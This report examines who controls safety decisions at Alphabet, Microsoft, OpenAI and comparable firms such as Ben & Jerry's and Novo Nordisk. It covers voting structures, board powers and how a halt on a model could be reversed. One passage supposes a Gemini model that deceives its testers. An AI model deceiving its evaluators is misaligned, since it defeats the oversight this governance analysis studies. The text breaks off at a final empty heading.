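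## Alphabet and Microsoft: founders outside management, and no controlling shareholder

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but neither runs it. Page handed the chief executive's job to Sundar Pichai in 2019. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. At both companies the chief executive could lose the job over an expensive safety decision, which cannot happen to Zuckerberg or Musk without their consent.

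### Alphabet's shares and its founders' votes

Alphabet already has the kind of non-voting shares that Meta is trying to create. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives these figures for April 2026:

| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, publicly traded | 1 | 5,824 million | 48.1% | 41.1% |
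| B, held mostly by insiders | 10 | 836 million | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C, publicly traded | 0 | 5,456 million | 45.0% | 0% |

Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), but they own much less of the company. Brin held about 360 million Class C shares in February 2026, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), and with his Class B shares he owns about 5.9% of Alphabet. Page's Class B shares alone are 3.2% of the company. If he has about as many Class C shares as Class B, as Brin does, he owns about 6.4%.

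On that assumption, the two founders own about 12% of Alphabet and control 52.7% of the votes, a control gap of about 40 percentage points. If a safety halt cost Alphabet $10 billion, they would together bear about $1.2 billion. An investor proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* put the founders' combined stake at about 11%.

Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, and issuing these shares doesn't change anyone's voting power. In June 2026, shareholders approved another 200 million of them for staff pay.

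Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone. If they disagreed and all shares were voted, Page would need just under half of the remaining votes to win, and Brin slightly more than half. A founder who wanted to abandon a safety policy could therefore lose to the other founder and the outside shareholders. This check, which Meta and SpaceX lack, works only when Page and Brin disagree.

### From the founders to Google DeepMind

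Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's ten-member board. Shareholders elect all the directors every year and can remove them with or without cause, so the two founders together can choose the whole board. The board appoints Pichai, who owns less than 1% of the voting shares.

Pichai oversees Google DeepMind, the division that builds Alphabet's Gemini models. Its longtime head, Demis Hassabis, gave up that job in August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the division and reports to Pichai. His new title is senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Several engineers told Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, that they feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

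Suppose Kavukcuoglu halts the training of a new Gemini model because it has deceived its testers. Pichai could restart the run the same day. If Pichai supported the halt, the board could still overrule or dismiss him, and Page and Brin could replace the board. But with the founders' support, the halt could continue even if every other shareholder objected.

Reversing the halt at Alphabet would take more people than at Meta, where Zuckerberg could do it alone. Page and Brin would have to persuade Pichai to restart training, or get the board to order it. Several people would know about the disagreement, and one of them might resign or warn the public. But if the founders insisted, nobody outside the board and management could stop them.

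Outside shareholders have supported equal voting rights more than AI oversight. In June 2026, 31.1% of the votes cast were for a proposal to give each share one vote. Excluding the Class B votes, as in the Meta figures, support was about 96%. By the same method, about 38% of outside votes were for a report on oversight of the data used to train AI, 29% were for a report on AI-generated misinformation, and 11.5% were for adding AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. As at Meta, these AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes.

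Alphabet's board opposed the audit committee proposal partly because the board had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee, which met once in 2025, helps the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It could alert other directors to a dangerous model, but Page and Brin can remove its members along with the rest of the board.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

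Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a person familiar with the deal said the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to give an Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created, meaning any system that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

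DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had a plan to fund research by designing games, so he could have turned Google down. After the sale, DeepMind depended on Google's money. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. It still had some influence, because many of its researchers were loyal to Hassabis and might have followed him to a rival.

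DeepMind's work in health care showed how little an outside panel could do if Google changed its plans. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to review DeepMind's work with British hospitals, which involved sensitive patient data. In November 2018 Google announced that it would move the hospital project into a new division, Google Health, and the panel's work ended.

DeepMind's leaders spent several years negotiating with Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes their proposals for a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google thought independence made no sense after it had invested so much in DeepMind. It ended the talks in April 2021, according to a summary of the Wall Street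 Journal's reporting by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind could not have solved the problem by adopting its own strict safety rule, because a wholly owned subsidiary cannot bind its parent. The parent chooses the subsidiary's directors, so if DeepMind's board had resolved never to hand over a dangerous model, Google could have replaced the directors and cancelled the resolution.

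A contract between DeepMind and Google would have had the same weakness unless an outsider could enforce it, because Google could have told DeepMind to waive its rights. The founders could have held a personal right to enforce the contract, for instance, or an independent foundation could have held shares with a veto over the use of DeepMind's most powerful systems. Either arrangement would have needed Google's consent, which became much harder to get once Google owned the company.

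In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Separating them would now mean dividing staff, computers and models as well as changing DeepMind's legal form.

### The promise not to build weapons

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI weapons after its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles on 7 June.

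Google's *AI Principles* listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies mainly intended to injure people. They also included technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google could proceed with a risky one if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

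Google may have lost a large contract because of the principles. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing deal worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the security approvals the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications. In the revised principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out weapons. Hassabis announced the change with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. A decade earlier, Hassabis had said that the terms of DeepMind's sale barred military use of its technology.

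Pichai could make the weapons promise without asking shareholders, and Google's management could withdraw it the same way. The employees who had demanded it had no contractual right to keep it in force. Page and Brin had enough votes to add a ban to Alphabet's charter if the board proposed one, but they and the board could later have removed it.

Even so, the promise lasted more than six and a half years, far longer than xAI's status as a benefit corporation. Google also announced its change, while xAI had not announced its own. The announcement gave employees and customers a chance to object to the change, but they could not block it.

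Employees can also push a company to move faster. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of its protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' aggressive offers, the chance to own shares before those rivals went public, and frustration that Google had fallen behind on coding tests. A long safety halt could worsen that frustration.

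### How Microsoft decides without a controlling shareholder

Microsoft has one class of common stock, with one vote per share. Institutions own most of it. The largest holders include Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the shares. Both run index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index instead of picking a few. Shareholders elect the directors every year. The board appoints the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who also chairs the board.

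No shareholder can order Microsoft to sacrifice profit for safety. Nadella could halt a model, but he and the directors would have to defend the cost to investors, who can threaten them without holding a majority. In 2013 ValueAct Capital, an investment firm with less than 1% of Microsoft's shares, pressed for changes and secured the option of a board seat, because larger institutions might have supported it in a contested election. Gerstner had no such threat behind his 2022 letter to Meta.

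Microsoft's shareholders have voted on AI several times. In December 2023 about 21% of votes supported a report on AI misinformation, and a year later about 36% supported one on the sources of AI training data. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, sponsored the training-data proposal and a similar one at Alphabet in 2026. At Alphabet about 38% of outside votes were in favour, but the Class B votes reduced the official result to 12%. Institutional investors at the two companies seem to have similar views, though a shareholder who wants a report may still oppose a costly halt.

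Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, now runs Microsoft's AI division. According to Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, he said in September 2026 that the industry should not build something it cannot control. He had gone further in December 2025, when he said Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from human control. Yet Microsoft did not publicly accept the 2026 proposal for AI companies to coordinate.

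Suleyman cannot turn his stated position into a binding rule. Nadella could overrule him, and a later chief executive could decide that a worrying system was controllable. Such a statement would be harder to abandon if it specified which test failures would stop work and who outside the company would see the results. Even a strict rule at Microsoft would not necessarily stop work at OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake.

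### Pressure from the market and protection for the board

Dispersed ownership makes an expensive safety measure harder to adopt, but it can protect one the board has already adopted. Suppose Microsoft's directors decide that no new model can go on sale without approval from a committee of independent directors. Unlike Zuckerberg, Nadella cannot dismiss directors who refuse approval. Microsoft's investors could, but a hostile investor would have to win over many large institutions, probably in a public campaign lasting months.

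The protection is much weaker for a policy that Nadella adopts himself. He could relax it without a shareholder vote, and the public might not find out unless an employee or outside evaluator disclosed the change. One person can therefore quietly reverse a policy at a widely held company unless the board has reserved the decision for itself or someone else is checking.

Widely held companies sometimes give up sales. In 2021 CSET counted Microsoft among the companies that had restricted police access to their facial recognition technology. But such sales were a tiny part of Microsoft's business, so investors had little reason to object. Halting a leading AI model could cost billions of dollars and send customers to competitors.

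### Whether index funds would gain from less racing

An index fund that owns part of Microsoft usually also owns part of Alphabet, Meta and many other companies. Economists call this common ownership. It might make the fund more willing to accept a safety halt at Microsoft, because gains on its other shares would offset some of its losses.

Suppose a halt costs Microsoft C. Other companies in the fund gain G when customers switch to them, and the halt prevents expected losses of H across the fund's other holdings. If the fund owns the same fraction of every company, it comes out ahead when

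G + H > C

If C is $10 billion and G is $6 billion, H has to exceed $4 billion. A halt that reduced the chance of a $5 trillion accident by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough, because it would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. But H could be close to zero if Microsoft's rivals kept building equally dangerous models. The fund would gain more if all the companies slowed down together, though arranging that could expose it to an antitrust case.

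Some research suggests that common ownership softens competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that it raised ticket prices on the average US airline route by 3% to 7%. The paper also found higher fares after BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which changed the airlines' ownership for reasons unrelated to ticket prices. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) proposed a way this could happen without instructions from investors. They found that executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance in industries with more common ownership, which gives executives less reason to compete hard.

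Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. The earlier study's measure of common ownership combined data on investors with each airline's market share. They found that market shares, not ownership, explained the link with prices. Even if the original result is right, raising fares is very different from delaying a technology that investors expect to be enormously profitable.

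Fund managers also have little financial reason to press for caution because their clients receive nearly all of any gain, as Bebchuk and Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). A manager that charges 0.05% a year and adds $1 billion to the value of its clients' holdings earns only about $500,000 more a year. Under guidance issued by the American securities regulator's staff in February 2025, a large fund that makes its vote for directors conditional on a change of policy may also lose access to the simpler disclosure rules for passive investors.

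Index funds could have some influence at Microsoft, where they are among the largest holders, but they have very little at Alphabet. BlackRock has about 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, and Vanguard had about 3.5% according to its last combined report, for a total of about 6%, compared with the founders' 52.7%. Index funds are also heavily invested in companies whose share prices depend on rapid progress in AI. A slowdown that reduced those prices could cost them more than they expected to save by preventing accidents.

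## Ben & Jerry's and foundation-owned companies: guardians of a mission before AI

After selling their company to Google, DeepMind's founders spent years asking for an independent legal structure. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, had an independent board written into the terms of its sale to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000. The board was meant to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission indefinitely, but by late January 2026 all the independent directors had gone.

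### The powers Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever (2000) valued its offer at $326 million, and Ben & Jerry's had annual sales of $237 million.

The *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) created an 11-member board. Unilever, the only shareholder, controlled two seats, the chief executive's and one other. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever had to elect the people they named. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The board had three main powers:

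- It had "primary responsibility" for preserving the company's historical social mission.
- It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably decided that the step would damage the brand's essential integrity.
- It divided up the company's charitable donations, which started at $1.1 million a year and rose with prices and sales.

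Unilever kept control of finance and operations. It could hire and dismiss the chief executive after consulting the board, and it made the final decision on the annual business plan. It had to keep up the donations for ten years. After that, it could end them if it reasonably found the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, unacceptable. The directors also had to follow Unilever's code of conduct.

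For about 20 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the former directors and the charity say that during this period the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They also quote a former Unilever chief counsel on the board's permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

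### The dispute over sales in the occupied territories

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. The company told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The public announcement also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Fried and Reiter recount that the chief executive had inserted that sentence over the board's objections. The website's staff worked for the chief executive, so the directors had to send their own statement to NBC.

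At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Unilever's market value fell very quickly by almost $10 billion, but the company had also released disappointing financial results, so nobody can say how much of the fall the Ben & Jerry's decision caused.

In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The merger agreement let the board block the chief executive's use of the trademark, but Unilever made this transfer itself. The board sued, claiming that the transfer broke the agreement and that Unilever had refused to pay the independent directors. The two sides settled that December, before the court reached a final decision on the transfer.

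Under the settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected the first two, and an arbitrator upheld its decision. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza. It later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who cooperated with the board. Unilever denies censorship and says the chief executive resigned.

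### How the independent board lost its place

In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the charity, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the charity's trustees were resisting an audit. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which began trading in December. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others.

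Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. Fried and Reiter write that the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, but the former directors say Magnum removed them. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that the board shrank from eight members to two, both linked to the owners. The company told VermontBiz that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (*Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*).

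Federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit on 21 August 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the removal of directors. Unilever had made its promises to Ben & Jerry's, so once it bought the company, it owned the party entitled to enforce them.

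Castel's ruling still lets the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments can continue. But a few days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charity. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed the new directors improperly, which it denies. They have backgrounds in civil rights, economic equity and similar fields (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*) and may take the mission seriously, but they were appointed by the company whose conduct they are supposed to check.

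Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, 2026). Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

### Fried and Reiter's warning to investors

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the risk that guardians will cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also setting back their own mission. These guardians choose their own successors and can override investors. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

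They trace the risk to two features of the guardians' position. Investors cannot replace the guardians and so cannot stop them from making expensive decisions. The company also cannot reward guardians for doing good, because benefit to society has no agreed measure comparable to profit. Guardians therefore have no financial stake in how their decisions turn out. In Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, B/α, a guardian with no shares has an α of zero, so there is no limit to the loss the guardian would accept.

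Fried and Reiter predict that companies that install guardians in the future will also give investors a "kill switch" to remove them, as Anthropic did. They expect the threat of removal to deter guardians from decisions that cost investors too much.

Supporters of guardians reply that advanced AI could pose risks to all of society that conventional governance can't manage, according to Governance Intelligence. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians.

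Other scholars worry instead that guardians will do too little. An AI company needs investors' money and needs to keep founders and employees who own shares. Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter cite, notes that venture capital funds often pay in stages and can use the next payment to push a company to give safety less weight. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen and present their own concern as an addition to it.

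Fried and Reiter's evidence is limited to two failures, at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's case can also support the opposite lesson. The board's independence let it impose costs on Unilever, but its plan backfired because Unilever could transfer the sales rights without the board's consent. A stronger board might have ended the sales. Fried and Reiter themselves acknowledge that one could say the arrangement worked as intended if guardians harm investors but advance their mission.

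Fried and Reiter have a better argument that a boycott in one of the world's most divisive conflicts did not fit the company's mission. The articles describe that mission as "nonpartisan" and focused on children and families, the environment and sustainable farming. The directors could reply that the articles also mention eliminating injustice in "international communities". When a purpose is vague, the guardians have to decide what it means, and an unhappy owner has grounds to say they have exceeded their powers.

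### Foundations with votes and a stake

In northern Europe, foundations control many large companies by owning their shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation holds about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes, because its unlisted A shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares. Its articles forbid it from selling the A shares. It has no owners who could demand payouts or sell control, and it needs approval from Danish authorities to change its purpose.

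The Novo Nordisk Foundation's control gap, about 49 percentage points, is slightly larger than Zuckerberg's at Meta. But the foundation depends on its shares for the money it gives to medical research and other causes. If a decision costs Novo Nordisk $10 billion, the foundation bears $2.8 billion of the loss. Its directors then have less to give away, though they don't lose the money personally.

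The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power in 2025, after the company had lost ground to competitors in weight-loss drugs. It wanted faster and wider board changes than the directors would accept. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. Ben & Jerry's guardians never had such power over the people running their company.

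However, the foundation used its control to improve the business. Fried and Reiter point out that its charitable work depends on Novo Nordisk's profits, so it has little reason to fight with other investors. Its long record of control is therefore weak evidence that a foundation would accept a large loss to protect the public.

A charitable trust that supports a school for children in need holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate maker. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the company to make the trust less dependent on one investment. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the local community. He obtained a temporary court order against it, and the trustees abandoned the sale.

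Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated how these events affected Hershey's share price after adjusting for movements in the wider market. The proposed sale raised the price by more than 25%, and its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They calculated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, and they criticise the attorney general for it. Yet the case shows that an outside official can keep a structure in place after its guardians want to abandon it, though this protection depends on the official's motives, which may be electoral.

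### Survival, time horizon and returns

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a Danish estimate that about 60% of such companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

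That difference probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, because founders tend to transfer companies that have already succeeded rather than struggling start-ups. The finding on debt is more relevant to safety, since a company that owes little can survive a longer halt in sales.

Foundation ownership does not seem to require poor returns. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed at least as well as other companies listed there, after adjusting for risk. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found better performance among Danish foundation-owned companies whose foundations kept more distance from the company's management, for example by having different people on the two boards.

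These studies measure profits and longevity. They do not show how often a foundation made its company give up a profitable product for the public's sake, which is the decision an AI company's guardians might face.

### The New York Times and Patagonia

In 1997 the Ochs-Sulzberger family set up a trust whose stated aim is to keep the New York Times independent. The trust holds most of the special shares that elect 70% of the company's directors. The family fills the eight trustee seats, and six trustees must agree before the company can change its share structure. Family members who benefit from the trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties, but readers can't.

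Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, has no outside investors who could object to its guardians. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting shares, 2% of the company, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to a nonprofit that spends the company's spare profits on protecting the environment. The family guides the trust, which elects Patagonia's board. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so under American law a person named in the trust document or appointed by a court generally enforces it.

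### Which guardians lasted

| Guardian | Power over directors | Source of money | Who can enforce the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Chose their own successors on a board with limited powers | Payments from the owner | Mainly the company, which the owner controls |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Elects a majority | Its own shares | Danish authorities |
| Hershey trust | Elects all of them | Its own shares | Pennsylvania's attorney general |
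| New York Times family trust | Elects 70% of them | Its own shares | Family beneficiaries |
| Patagonia Purpose Trust | Elects all of them | No large stake; profits go to a separate nonprofit | A named or court-appointed enforcer |

Ben & Jerry's guardians could choose their own successors, but that did not protect them. The guardians at Novo Nordisk, Hershey and the New York Times elect directors who can replace the chief executive. They also own shares, and the company can't withhold their dividends without also withholding other shareholders'. If these guardians abandon their purpose, someone outside the company's management can take action. Patagonia's trust has similar power over the company's board, but the trust is too new to count as a success.

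It is hard to tell which of these features matters most, because the long-lasting guardians rarely asked outside investors to accept a large loss. An AI company's guardians may have to do so. With only the powers of Ben & Jerry's board, they could forbid the chief executive to release a dangerous model, but the parent company might transfer the model to another subsidiary and release it from there.

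## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, which is more power than Unilever ever gave Ben & Jerry's independent directors. A committee of the Foundation's board can also block a model's release. In November 2023, an earlier board of the same nonprofit used its strongest power when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days.

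### A charity above a company with capped profits

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from former employees and legal advocates, reproduces an email in which Altman suggested that "someone other than Google" should develop advanced AI first. He thought a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world.

Donations could not pay for enough computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. The cap made enormous profits less attractive to investors, but it did little to make them patient about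 an ordinary delay, because an investor whose return fell from ten times their money to five lost as much as they would have in any other company.

The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary directly, and investors could not elect or remove board members. According to Not For Private Gain, the subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

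### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but the charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

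OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met these conditions. Suppose its board trusted a rival's values and gave the rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The promise would seem to apply, but if the board gave OpenAI a 65% chance, it could say that the rival was not ahead. That claim gets easier to make as the race gets closer, and OpenAI said a close race late in development was what it feared.

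A rival could not have enforced the promise, because it had no contract with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general had a stronger claim to enforce it. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". But a court would still have had to decide whether a project was close to AGI and shared the right values.

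The promise is still in the charter, but Index.vn reports that OpenAI left it out of the operating principles it issued in April 2026. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that, he is unlikely to conclude that somebody else will reach AGI first.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

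No investor had the votes to overrule the directors, but the directors could not pursue the mission without staff and computers. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned purchase of their shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, reportedly much of it in computing services that it had yet to supply. It already had rights to use OpenAI's models, so it could have hired most of the staff and carried on without the nonprofit.

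By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, who had changed sides and signed the employees' letter, left the board along with Toner and McCauley. Inside Philanthropy notes that D'Angelo is the only one of those directors still on the board.

Fuller explanations of Altman's removal came later, and they conflict. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for two days, said at the time that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report. The firm attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Two months later Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate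 information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

If Toner is right, safety was part of the dispute, because a board that receives false information cannot supervise safety. But the directors removed a popular leader without explaining why; they never asked employees to stop work on a dangerous model. Staff might accept a halt supported by test results and the chief executive, but they could also threaten to quit again if it put their shares at risk.

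### What changed in October 2025

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a minority shareholder and run its own charitable programmes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pushed back, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. OpenAI's lawyers told California in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that critics of the plan held "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

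The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that vote on directors. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

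| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26% at closing, plus a warrant |
| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right |
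| State supervision | General charity law | Charity law plus about 20 specific conditions |

When the deal closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. That is about 23% of the company at its $852 billion valuation, so new shares have probably diluted the stake. If they diluted Microsoft's stake equally, Microsoft holds about 24%.

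Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If 23% of the votes were cast against removal, the other shareholders would need about 87% of their own votes to reach two-thirds. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors could use this power to punish a cautious director but not to take over the board.

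The attorneys general's most important conditions concern safety. Most public benefit corporations let their boards balance competing interests, as The Fletcher School notes, but on safety and security matters OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the cost to shareholders. In principle, this gives them more freedom to accept a loss than the directors in the MPower case had, but that case did not involve such a clause, and it is uncertain how well the clause would hold up in court. OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), but the clause probably matters more than that change because it binds directors and names safety directly.

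The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. Its chair, computer science professor Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

Neither state's conditions mention halting a training run. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" and can require "mitigation measures", which could well include halting training, but the conditions expressly let it stop only releases. The contract that might settle the question is not public.

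The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares if its board chooses. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weakens its own rights. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but has no veto.

### Musk's lawsuit and the case for state supervision

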